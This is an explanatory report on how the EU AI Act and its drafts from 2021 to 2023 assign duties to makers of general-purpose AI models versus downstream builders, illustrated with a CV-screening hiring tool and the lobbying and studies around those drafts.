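# Lighter Regulatory Duties for General-Purpose AI Models

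## General-purpose models and the ways a law can lighten their makers' duties

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. Since 2021 lawmakers have disagreed about how much to require of the companies that make such models and of the companies that build products on them. The European Union has gone furthest in setting these duties in law. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. Much of the dispute concerns relief, which here means any rule that gives the makers of general-purpose models fewer, later or less enforceable duties than they would otherwise have.

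### From a language model to a hiring decision

The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains who has which duties under the Act with the example of a CV-screening tool's developer and a bank that uses the tool to screen applicants. Most such tools now involve a third company. For example, one company might train a language model and sell access to it. A second company might write software that sends the model each CV and the job description to get a score. An employer would then buy the software, and its recruiters would work from the resulting shortlist.

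*Article 3*, the list of definitions in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives the legal term for each of them. A provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The first company is therefore the provider of a general-purpose model. The second is the provider of an AI system and, because it builds on a model, also a "downstream provider". The employer is the "deployer" because it uses the tool under its own authority.

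Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examined a tool of this kind with a bank's software developers and compliance staff. The software extracts facts from the CV, turns them into numbers that a computer can compare, scores the applicant against the job and ranks the results, and a human recruiter then makes the decision.

The tool might give low scores to good applicants from one language background. The employer knows the job and sees the rankings, so it may notice after some months that these applicants rarely reach the shortlist. It can overrule the tool or stop using it, but it cannot tell where the fault lies. The tool's builder can narrow down the cause by writing test CVs that differ only in the detail at issue, or by deleting one attribute at a time and recording how the score changes. It can then rewrite its instructions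 to the model, set up an alert for skewed rankings or switch to another model. But if the cause lies in the text the first company used to train the model, the builder can only work around it.

Only the model's maker knows in full what went into training, and with a closed model only the maker can retrain it. Yet the maker has never seen the job description, the applicants or the builder's instructions, and may not know that the hiring tool exists. Many builders reach a model through an intermediary. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists Hugging Face, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure among the hosts. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that the builder may then have no contract with the model's maker. The builder may also be surprised when the maker updates its model, because applicants' scores can shift even though the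 builder has changed nothing.

If the maker has published the model openly, the builder can run more of its own tests, such as measuring which features of a CV most affect the score. Punzi and colleagues warn that even an open model remains hard to interpret.

The AI Act requires a model's maker to keep detailed technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and to give a shorter set of facts to builders who use the model. Punzi and colleagues find that the shorter set doesn't give a builder enough information to prove that a hiring tool meets the law, because it leaves out the detailed account of how the maker trained the model and why it made its main design choices. Trade secret protection can further reduce the information builders receive.

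A second channel is contractual. The European Commission's *Article 25*, from the same online edition, obliges the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the suppliers will give. Since the July 2026 amendments, the text expressly names suppliers of an "AI model". Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from this duty unless the component is a general-purpose model. The AI Office may publish template contract terms but, according to Punzi and colleagues, had not done so as of November 2026.

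How far the contractual duty should extend is debatable. Schnurr would apply it only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and would let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. The reason is that a company cannot sign an agreement with another it cannot identify. The proposal would also spare many model makers much work. It appeared in a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although CERRE, the think tank behind the series, attributes the views to the author alone.

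The way the supply chain works supports arguments both for and against relief. A model's maker can fairly object that it cannot judge a hiring tool it has never seen. Schnurr adds that suppliers who find the duties uncertain or excessive may refuse to serve high-risk products, including medical ones that could do much good. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that software companies have sometimes pushed risk management on to users who lacked practical control over the risk. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), the few companies at the top of the chain also hold immense market power, which makes it hard for a small builder to insist on better information. The case for duties on the maker looks strongest for faults that only the maker can find or repair, and is much weaker for faults that begin in the builder's instructions or in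 the employer's idea of a good candidate.

### Intended purpose, and a product that has none

Under the AI Act's risk-based approach, duties grow with the danger of the use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels. The law bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems (such as those used in hiring), requires openness about some others (such as chatbots), and adds no duties for the rest. One reason the Commission gives for regulating AI is that people often cannot find out why a system reached its result, so a rejected job applicant may struggle to show unfair treatment.

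A system's risk level depends on its intended purpose, an idea from EU product-safety law. The Act defines this as the use the provider has in mind, as set out in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This works well for the hiring tool. Its builder advertises it for ranking applicants, and the Act lists filtering job applications as high-risk, so the high-risk duties apply.

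A language model can rank job applicants, but it can also summarise a contract or write a poem. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* observes that the concept of intended purpose is hard to apply to such tools. If a maker's duties depend only on the purpose it declares, a maker who declares none has no duties. If they depend on everything the model could do, the maker must meet the duties for hiring, medicine and policing all at once, mostly for uses that no customer has in mind.

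The Act deals with this by separating the model from the system. A model is a component that becomes part of a system when someone adds what a user needs, such as an interface and safety filters. Schnurr's examples of systems are ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on its own model, GPT, and Copilot, which Microsoft built on another company's model. Only a system can be high-risk under the Act, while general-purpose models have their own chapter.

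ChatGPT and Copilot are "general-purpose AI systems". Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), such a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising contradicts the exclusion. This is a strict reading, and the guidelines are a draft that would not be binding even in final form.

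If the employer skips the hiring tool and has its recruiters paste CVs into an ordinary chatbot that nobody has classed as high-risk, it probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system by changing the chatbot's purpose, and takes on all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider must then help with technical documentation, known failures and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. A clear and consistent exclusion therefore keeps a general-purpose product off the high-risk list and removes its maker's duty to help.

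The line between model and system is uncertain. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the Act does not settle how much a company must change a model before it becomes the provider of a new one. This threshold determines whether a builder that trains a bought model further on its own hiring records has only the duties of a system provider or also those of a model provider.

### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

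"Lighter" needs something to measure against, and in the EU the natural measure is the list of duties for high-risk systems. The builder of the hiring tool must:

- run a risk management process for as long as the tool is in use, covering foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, and act on what it finds;
- govern its data, which for a builder that trains nothing itself means showing that its test CVs resemble the real ones in language, format and the people who wrote them;
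- write technical documentation that lets an authority check the tool against the law;
- make the tool keep logs, so that someone can later trace a faulty ranking;
- give the employer instructions that state what the tool can and cannot do;
- design the tool so that a recruiter can understand a score, question it and overrule it;
- reach a suitable level of accuracy, and protect the tool against errors and attacks;
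- complete a conformity assessment before sale, meaning a procedure to demonstrate that the tool meets these requirements, and repeat it after any substantial change.

An independent body must carry out the assessment for some kinds of system. The provider must also have a quality management system, register the tool in a public EU database and report serious incidents. The employer has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, tell workers and applicants about the tool, and explain a decision to an affected applicant who asks.

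Punzi and colleagues turned the core requirements into a checklist for a hiring tool, with 94 items and 488 questions. Those numbers depend on how finely the researchers chose to divide the law, and nobody has yet tried the checklist on a working product, so they don't measure cost. They do show how many answers a builder needs, some of which the model's maker has.

The maker's list of duties is much shorter. It must document the model, inform those who build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of the most capable models have additional duties.

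### The forms of relief

Legislatures have six main ways to lighten the load on model makers.

- They can exclude general-purpose models from the law altogether.
- They can shift duties downstream, so that the company that builds or uses the finished system does the work.
- They can rely on self-regulation, in which model makers draw up or sign commitments that no authority enforces.
- They can set a threshold, so that duties fall only on models above a certain size or on companies above a certain revenue.
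- They can exempt developers who publish their models openly, or developers who are small.
- They can delay, as the EU did in 2026 when it moved the start of the duties for hiring tools from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Many thresholds are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers use it as a rough stand-in for capability because a developer can estimate it before anyone tests the finished model.

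The hiring tool's builder has as many duties when the law excludes general-purpose models as when it shifts duties downstream, but under exclusion the builder also loses any legal claim to information from the model's maker. A threshold does little for the rejected applicant, because a model far too small to reach it can still rank people unfairly. Thresholds are aimed at what the AI Act calls "systemic risk", meaning large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. The Commission's examples include help with chemical or biological attacks and escape from human control.

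Relief for most models can coexist with heavy duties for a few, so the same law can count as relief for a small model maker and a new burden for a large one. The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models, and US state laws on frontier models apply only to the largest developers.

### How the EU makes a law

The Commission, the EU's executive, writes a proposal. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and the elected Parliament then amend it separately. Once each has a position, their negotiators meet with the Commission in three-way talks, or "trilogues", to agree on one text. The Council and the Parliament must then both formally approve it.

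The AI Act took more than three years to pass through these stages. The Commission proposed it in April 2021. European Sources Online dates the Council's position to 6 December 2022, the Parliament's to 14 June 2023 and the informal agreement to 9 December 2023. The Parliament approved the agreed text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May.

A negotiating position is not binding, and either the Parliament or the Council can give up its own during the talks. During work on the 2026 amendments, the Parliament adopted one set of changes on 26 March. By 16 June it had replaced them with the text it had agreed with the Council (European Parliament, 2026), which became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026).

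Even after adoption, the Commission can change some of the Act's details by itself, including the list of high-risk uses, within limits the Act sets. It also publishes guidelines on how it reads the law, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

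## 2021 and 2022: The proposal to exempt general-purpose AI and the first drafts to include it

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. Its heaviest duties applied to systems with a high-risk intended purpose, and the Commission saw no need even to define general-purpose AI. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, cites Council minutes that record the Commission's reason: "only high-risk use is regulated".

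Under this proposal, the builder of the hiring tool had to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the proposal effectively exempted the model's developer, though not expressly. A model with no set use could not be high-risk, and Article 28 implied that its developer became responsible only if it significantly adapted the model for a high-risk use.

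### Article 52a and the missing purpose

The presidency of the Council passes to a different member state every six months, and the country that holds it drafts the Council's compromises. Slovenia held it in the second half of 2021 and proposed to write the exemption into the law as a new Article 52a. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the accompanying recital, the paragraph that explains the rule. General-purpose systems, on this reasoning, have no intended purpose in the Act's sense, so selling or using one should not in itself trigger any duty. (The drafts of 2021 and 2022 speak of general-purpose "systems" and use the word for bare models too.)

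Article 52a placed the duties on whoever chose a high-risk use for a general-purpose system. A company became the provider if it sold the system under its own name for such a use or built it into a high-risk product, even without changing it. Anyone who used the system for a high-risk purpose also became a provider, so an employer whose recruiters pasted CVs into a general language model would have had a provider's duties. These rules applied whether or not the system was open source.

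A maker that advertised its model for ranking job applicants would have lost the exemption, but one that advertised no specific use would have kept it, even if many of its customers made hiring software. Article 52a also did not require the maker to give those customers any information.

A week later, Malgieri and Tiani (2021) wrote in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* that the change could bring developers more clarity and fewer burdens, but could also create gaps in protection. It did add clarity, since companies could now see from the text who was responsible, but the responsible company would often have been unable to fix the fault.

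### The French text: selected duties and two ways out

France took over the presidency in January 2022. Its compromise of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a, 4b and 4c.

Article 4b covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. The high-risk rules referred to a system's intended purpose, which a general-purpose system lacks, so the French drafters told makers to read those references as "possible use" as a high-risk system. A language model that can rank job applicants would have fallen under Article 4b even if its maker had never considered recruitment.

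The maker then had to meet some of the requirements for high-risk systems:

- risk management (Article 9);
- data governance (Article 10);
- technical documentation (Article 11);
- instructions on what the system can and cannot do (parts of Article 13);
- accuracy, robustness and protection against attacks (Article 15).

The French text left out logging, human oversight and the duty to design the system so that users can interpret its results. This division is reasonable because the builder of the hiring tool designs the screen on which a recruiter sees a score and decides whether to overrule it, and the builder's software is the natural place to record each ranking. The model's maker is responsible for the CVs and web pages in the training data.

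Makers would have assessed their own compliance, with no independent body and no check on their quality management. They would have had to monitor their systems after release, keep the documentation for ten years and give builders of high-risk products the information they needed, subject to protection for trade secrets.

There were two exemptions. Under Article 4c, Article 4b did not apply to a provider that had explicitly excluded high-risk uses in the instructions or other accompanying information. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that learned of statistically significant trends of misuse had to take all necessary measures to prevent further misuse.

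A second exemption, in Article 55a(3), freed micro, small and medium-sized enterprises from all of Article 4b. EU law defines these as companies with fewer than 250 staff that also stay below certain financial limits. The exemption depended on the size of the company, not on how many products relied on its model, although a small team can publish a model that thousands of developers use.

Both exceptions removed all of the maker's duties, including the duty to inform builders. A builder that bought its model from a small maker, or from one with a valid exclusion, would have been in the same position as under Article 52a. According to the minutes of the Council's meeting on 17 May, which Schyns obtained, some member states welcomed the French rules, while others still wanted general-purpose AI kept out of the regulation.

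### The Council position: more duties, later

The Czech presidency, which took over in July, reached a compromise by leaving the details for later. The Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022), which ministers adopted on 6 December, extended Article 4b from some of the high-risk requirements to the whole chapter, including logging and human oversight. But the requirements would bind makers only once the Commission had adopted implementing acts to "specify and adapt" them. An implementing act is a detailed rule that the Commission makes under a power in the main law, in this case after a vote by a committee of member-state representatives. The Commission would first have to consult and assess the likely impact.

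The Council explained that this procedure would leave member states with the final say. The Parliament would have had no vote on what makers had to do. Bitkom, a German association of more than 2,000 digital companies, objected in its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022) that it was inappropriate to hand so central a question to the EU's administration.

Schyns says the compromise put off the decision for at least a year and a half, but the text set 18 months after entry into force as the latest date for adopting the implementing acts. The text had no fallback, so if the Commission had missed the deadline, makers would have had no high-risk requirements to meet until it adopted the acts. The start of the duty to inform builders did not depend on these acts, so on a plain reading that duty would have applied together with the rest of the law.

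Article 4c remained, with small changes. The provider now had to exclude "all" high-risk uses and act on any misuse it learned of, even without a statistical trend. Its measures only had to be proportionate to the scale and seriousness of the misuse.

Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* notes that the rules on general-purpose AI had not changed since the Czech draft of late September. Member states' ambassadors approved the full text on 18 November, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

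For the hiring tool, the three texts would have worked out as follows.

| | Slovenian text, November 2021 | French text, May 2022 | Council position, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maker that allows high-risk uses** | No duties | Risk management, data governance, documentation, instructions, accuracy and security; information for the builder (small and medium-sized makers exempt) | Information for the builder from the start; high-risk requirements once an implementing act has adapted them |
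| **Maker that validly excludes high-risk uses** | No duties | Must act on significant trends of misuse | Must act on any misuse it learns of |
| **Builder of the hiring tool** | All duties of a high-risk provider | All duties of a high-risk provider | All duties of a high-risk provider |

The builder's legal duties are the same in every version, but the drafts changed how much of the work it would have to do without help.

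### The case for regulating only the use

Business groups argued that a model does no harm until someone applies it. BusinessEurope (2022), the European employers' federation, wrote that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic" of a law based on risk, and pointed out that the Commission had left such systems out of its own draft. The software industry group BSA and nine other associations argued that many uses of general-purpose AI carry little risk, and that the Czech proposal would badly affect open-source development in Europe, according to *Tech Lobby Urges EU to Avoid Regs on "General AI"* (Bordelon, 2022).

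This criticism of Article 4b is valid. Almost any capable language model "may be used" to screen applicants, so the article would have covered even a company whose customers used its model only to write advertising copy. As late as September 2023, Microsoft (2023) complained that the Council's text in effect classified every system without a specific purpose as high-risk in advance. The text did not formally do so, but the difference would have been small for a maker that could not use Article 4c.

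The large US companies added that compliance was impossible. In an open letter to the Czech presidency that Schyns quotes, Microsoft argued that nobody can meet the high-risk requirements for a tool without knowing its purpose. Google told the Commission in July 2022 that the rules on data governance and transparency, among others, would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". The US government made much the same argument in an informal paper to the Czech presidency, and asked the EU to distinguish a system's original developer from the organisation that uses it for a high-risk purpose.

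A maker can foresee broad types of use more easily than the details of a particular one. The Act's public list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications, so a maker can test whether its model scores two CVs differently when only the name changes. But it can't know the job, the applicants or how closely a recruiter will check the ranking. A maker therefore needs to know the purpose to meet some of the requirements, but this matters much less for others, such as recording where the training data came from.

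Most of these groups wanted model makers to keep some responsibility. Bitkom preferred a duty to cooperate along the supply chain. It proposed assigning each requirement to the company best able to control the risk and leaving the details to contracts between supplier and builder. Such contracts help only builders with enough bargaining power to insist on them. An industry *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022) asked for separate legal roles for developers and deployers, because the draft's "provider" and "user" did not distinguish them well enough.

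BusinessEurope also warned that makers would stop supplying products in high-risk areas, leaving Europe without access to them. It gave no figures and called for an impact assessment in the same statement.

### The reply: who can repair the model

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, argued against exempting general-purpose AI while the Council was still working on the French text. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) argues chiefly that one system can underlie several hundred products, so a single flaw can spread to all of them. The paper gives the example of a language model with an anti-Muslim bias, which could affect news articles, teaching materials and chatbots.

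Gebru and colleagues, a group from the AI Now Institute and other organisations, also argued that companies further down the supply chain mostly cannot examine a model's training data or the gaps in its testing, while its developer can. Some harms, such as the reproduction of private addresses or medical documents from the training data, can occur whatever these companies do with the model. The group named CV screening as one of the high-risk tasks for which companies adapt such models. A law that regulates only the use would leave a company that builds a CV-screening tool responsible for faults in the model's training data.

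This is a strong answer to the claim that all risk comes from use, but it doesn't justify every duty in the high-risk chapter. It supports duties on data, testing, documentation and information, which are close to the ones the French text selected. The Council's extension of the duties to human oversight is harder to defend this way, although the implementing acts could have adapted that requirement or reduced it to very little.

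Both sides claimed to speak for small firms. The Future of Life Institute relied on ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI, which had argued that an exemption would leave the whole regulatory burden with the companies that use these models. ALLAI said small companies might find that burden too heavy or even technically impossible to meet, and could lose access to the best models as a result. BSA replied that, without an exemption, both large and small developers would face disproportionate obligations. According to Schyns, large technology companies asked members of the European Digital SME Alliance to sign BSA's letter, and the Alliance advised them not to because it saw no benefit for small businesses. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft and Meta, signed the letter. It says that it forms its positions with its member associations and that the rules would also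 have covered many European start-ups.

The Alliance had the better argument about the French text. Small makers were already exempt, so removing Article 4b would mainly have relieved large makers and taken away small builders' right to information.

The Future of Life Institute proposed its own versions of Articles 4a to 4c. Makers would have had to meet the accuracy and security requirements in full and the others "to the fullest extent possible", assess foreseeable misuse, and be assessed by an outside body. Several companies in the same supply chain could count as providers. The institute expected that assessing the model once would reduce the work for hundreds of builders. That is plausible for tests that every builder would otherwise repeat, but each builder would still have to assess its own product, and the paper has no estimate of the saving. Later researchers built formal models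 of where in the supply chain duties should fall.

### Whether the disclaimer would have emptied the duty

Article 4c let a maker avoid the duties by adding a sentence of exclusion to its instructions, and no authority had to approve the exclusion in advance. Gebru and colleagues compare this kind of disclaimer to the privacy notices that websites publish and few people read. They add that a disclaimer does not reduce risks already built into the model.

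The main safeguard was the rule that an exclusion did not count if the maker had sufficient reasons to expect misuse. Its effect would have depended on what counted as sufficient. If a general expectation of misuse was enough, no maker of a popular language model would have qualified, because any of them has reason to think that somebody will break the terms by using the model to rank applicants. If specific evidence was required, makers would have had an incentive not to look for it.

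OpenAI raised this second problem in a white paper for EU officials. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI allegedly lobbied EU* quotes the company as saying it commented in September 2022 at policymakers' request. OpenAI believed it qualified for the exemption but feared the misuse rule would cover all its general-purpose systems by default because it kept studying how people might misuse them.

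The white paper is also evidence of what a maker could foresee in 2022. OpenAI would not support using its language model GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but it might support a tool that drafted job advertisements for a person to check. OpenAI could enforce this distinction because customers used GPT-3 through the company's own servers, where it reviewed sign-ups and could stop repeated abuse. A maker that had published its model for download would have had far less control.

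OpenAI proposed dropping the misuse rule and exempting makers that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps against it. This would have removed the reward for ignorance, but makers would still have owed builders no information. Under Bitkom's proposal, an exclusion would have failed only if the maker was promoting its product for high-risk uses. A maker could also have allowed a particular customer to use the model for a high-risk purpose if the customer agreed in writing to take over the maker's duties. The maker would then have had to give the customer the information needed to fulfil them. Bitkom's proposal would have left makers with few duties beyond supplying that information.

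The Council's own wording was stricter. A maker that knowingly sold its model to the hiring tool's builder could hardly have claimed that it was excluding hiring in good faith. But if the builder had signed up through a cloud service without mentioning recruitment, the maker could probably have relied on its exclusion until it found out. It would then have had to stop the misuse, and the builder might have lost access to the model its product ran on. Article 4c gave every maker a reason to turn high-risk customers away, because only makers willing to accept such customers would have had to help them.

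Article 4c would therefore probably have freed most makers from the duties in Article 4b, leaving them only for makers that wanted to sell openly to hospitals, banks and recruiters. Strict enforcement of the good-faith condition could have prevented this, but an authority would have had to show what the maker had reason to expect. No authority ever applied Article 4c, but the final Act contains a similar rule, under which a clear exclusion ends the maker's duty to help a company that repurposes its chatbot.

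### Lobbying, and a divided Parliament

Schyns counted 1,012 meetings about AI between members of the European Parliament and 551 different lobbyists up to mid-January 2023. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56 per cent of the meetings, and academics, researchers and civil society for about a quarter. Google had the most meetings, with 28, followed by the consumer organisation BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14. The count covers AI in general, and it is incomplete because reporting is voluntary for most members and for their assistants. No comparable figures exist for the Council, where diplomats don't have to declare such contacts.

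Corporate Europe Observatory regards the delay in the Council's text as a win for the industry. The evidence is consistent with that view but does not prove it. Most of the documents on general-purpose AI in Schyns's report date from 2022, after the Commission had left such systems out and Slovenia had proposed to exempt them. The Council then adopted Article 4b even though Microsoft and others had asked it not to. The delay suited governments that could not agree as well as companies that wanted an impact assessment first.

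The Parliament's political groups disagreed just as widely in their 2022 amendments. The Greens and the Left wanted to treat every system with undetermined uses as high-risk. The liberal Renew group would have required only accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from the original maker, and the centre-right European People's Party would have added risk management, data governance and transparency. The conservative ECR group proposed an exemption in nearly the same words as Slovenia's Article 52a. The Parliament settled its position only in June 2023, when it gave foundation models their own duties in Article 28b.

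## 2023: Parliament's duties for foundation models and the call for self-regulation

OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before ministers adopted the Council's position on the AI Act. Within a year, how to regulate models like the one behind ChatGPT had become the main dispute over the Act. The Commission had prepared its proposal around 2019 and 2020, when such models were still a niche in the field, according to *A law for foundation models*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website.

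The chatbot's success strengthened both sides. It set off a race among US companies, which released new models or applications almost every week, and several leading AI experts called for a moratorium. European companies saw that they might lose the market. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, cost more than $100 million, according to the OECD essay, so only a few large or well-funded companies could build the most advanced models. Under the Commission's draft, a small European company that adapted such a model for hiring risked a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover for faults in the model. According to the Mozilla Foundation, 57 institutions and individuals signed the brief by Gebru and colleagues against exempting the makers.

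### Article 28b, duty by duty

The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its new Article 28b dealt with "foundation models", the older name for roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models. Parliament defined them as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks.

Under the adopted text, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a provider had to comply before releasing its model. It made no difference whether the provider sold the model by itself, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or published it under an open-source licence. The Parliament also dropped the Council's way out, so a provider could no longer avoid its duties by excluding high-risk uses. Every provider had to:

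- identify and reduce the risks it could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law, and document any that it could not remove;
- use only training data that it had examined for suitability and possible bias;
- reach "appropriate" levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety, cybersecurity and corrigibility (roughly, how well people can correct the model), and check this through extensive testing and methods such as evaluation with independent experts;
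- apply standards for saving energy and reducing waste once these existed, and make it possible to measure the model's consumption;
- write technical documentation and clear instructions that would let downstream providers meet their own duties, and keep the documentation for ten years;
- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of models for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system, train their models with safeguards against illegal output, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material used for training.

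Like the French text of 2022, Article 28b left logging and human oversight to the builder of the finished system. It went further on energy, registration and copyright, and it also covered small makers.

The Parliament also strengthened the position of the hiring tool's builder. If the builder integrated a foundation model directly into its tool, the model's provider would have had to supply documentation, technical access and other help. Article 28a dealt with bargaining power, the weak point of Bitkom's plan to leave these matters to contracts. A small company or start-up would not have been bound by unfair terms that a supplier imposed on it, such as a clause that let the supplier alone decide whether its documentation met the contract. The supplier would have had to prove that it had not imposed the term.

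Supporters of Article 28b acknowledged its weaknesses. The OECD essay calls the Parliament's version the most advanced approach to regulating foundation models, but also the result of a first brainstorming late in the negotiations. The text did not define an "appropriate" level of interpretability, and standards for testing models were still at an early stage. A small laboratory with a modest language model would have had the same duties as OpenAI. Large companies could have met these duties more easily, so the article might have protected the market leaders from competition. The essay proposed limiting the article to "systemic" models, which the Commission would designate by criteria such as investment, training compute, capabilities and number of users. The proposal was based on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which imposes extra duties on platforms with more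 than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

### How ten providers scored in June 2023

A day after the vote, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University compared the draft with what companies were already doing. In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, they counted 22 requirements for foundation models and selected the 12 that an outsider could check from public information. Three were about data, two about computing resources, four about the model itself and three about its deployment.

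The researchers wrote a scale from 0 to 4 for each of the 12 requirements, so the highest possible score was 48. Two of them independently graded ten providers, each on its flagship model, and the whole team then settled the differences. The two sets of grades had a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

BLOOM, an open model from the company Hugging Face and the BigScience research project, came first with 36 points. Google's PaLM 2 had 27, GPT-4 had 25 and Meta's LLaMA had 21, according to Tech Brew (2023). Anthropic, AI21 Labs and the German company Aleph Alpha each received less than a quarter of the points.

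Open and closed models failed on different requirements. EleutherAI, which publishes its models openly, scored 19 out of 20 on data and computing resources, while the closed model PaLM 2 scored 11 out of 12 on deployment. Many providers did badly on copyright, energy, risk mitigation and testing. None of the ten explained why it could not reduce the remaining risks. Klyman told Axios (*Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds*, 2023) that the most worrying result was how often providers kept quiet about whether their safety measures worked.

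Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compliance was feasible. Taking the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement gave a total of 42, higher than any single company had reached. Most of the gap concerned disclosure, and a closed provider could publish its data sources and energy use without losing control over its customers. It might still refuse for commercial reasons. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition, as well as safety, as a reason for withholding details of the data, hardware and training method.

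The study could not show how hard it would be to comply with the whole article. It left out ten requirements, including some of the most substantive, and the researchers warned that their scores therefore understated the difficulty. They also had to decide what vague duties required. A company that had tested its model thoroughly but kept the results private would have scored badly, and a high score did not mean that a model was safe. The study did not estimate the costs of compliance. The researchers were also involved in the policymaking, since their centre "extensively engaged with EU legislators" in the following months, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024).

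These results apply to the models and company practices of June 2023 and to a draft that never became law, so they do not show whether any provider complies with the AI Act today.

### The executives' letter

European executives responded two weeks later, on 30 June, with an open letter (Shin, 2023, *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’*). Their *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, also addressed to the Council and the Parliament, objected that the Parliament's text would heavily regulate foundation models whatever their use. The executives predicted disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks, which could drive innovative companies and investors out of Europe.

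The signatories included the heads of Siemens, Renault and Danone; Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun; and Cédric O, a former French state secretary for digital affairs. The three founders of Mistral AI, a new French company that develops language models, also signed, but nobody signed for Aleph Alpha.

The executives accepted safety tests before release, labels for AI-generated content and a duty of care in developing models, and wrote that these requirements "must be enforced". They wanted the law to state only broad principles, and an expert EU body to work out the details and adapt them as the technology changed. This would have fixed the vagueness of Article 28b only if the body worked quickly, because makers would have had few definite duties until it did so. The letter contained no cost estimate. A December article in Verfassungsblog (2023) estimated compliance costs at roughly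 1 per cent of development costs for models below the level of GPT-4, and argued that Mistral and Aleph Alpha could afford this.

### "Mandatory self-regulation"

By late October, the trilogue negotiators seemed close to agreeing on stricter rules for the most powerful models, the approach favoured by Spain, which held the Council presidency. In the second week of November, France, Germany and Italy came out against any binding rules for foundation models. Tech Policy Press reported that the Parliament's representatives ended a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room he would have put the law's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%".

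The three governments circulated their alternative on 18 November in a non-paper, an informal document used to float a position. They called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as reported in Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). They argued that the Act should regulate applications because "the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology itself.

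Makers would have had to publish model cards, short documents that describe how a model works, what it can do and what its limits are. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, the cards would also have included intended uses and the results of bias studies. An AI governance body could have written guidelines and checked the cards. The governments based the code on principles the G7 countries had agreed in their Hiroshima process on AI.

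Companies would have faced no sanctions at first. Lawmakers could have added them later, but only after systematic breaches of the code and a proper analysis and impact assessment of what had gone wrong, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Until then, the main pressure to comply would have come from the authority making suspected violations public.

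It is unclear what "mandatory" meant. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* describes voluntary rules that would bind a company once it had signed up to them. According to the article, an earlier idea was to bind only the major, mostly American, providers, but the governments wanted the code to cover small providers too because they feared that customers would otherwise trust smaller European ones less and take their business elsewhere. This reasoning conflicts with the complaint that rules are nothing but a burden on European companies. If customers prefer a provider that is subject to rules, then credible rules benefit the provider, and penalties make rules more credible.

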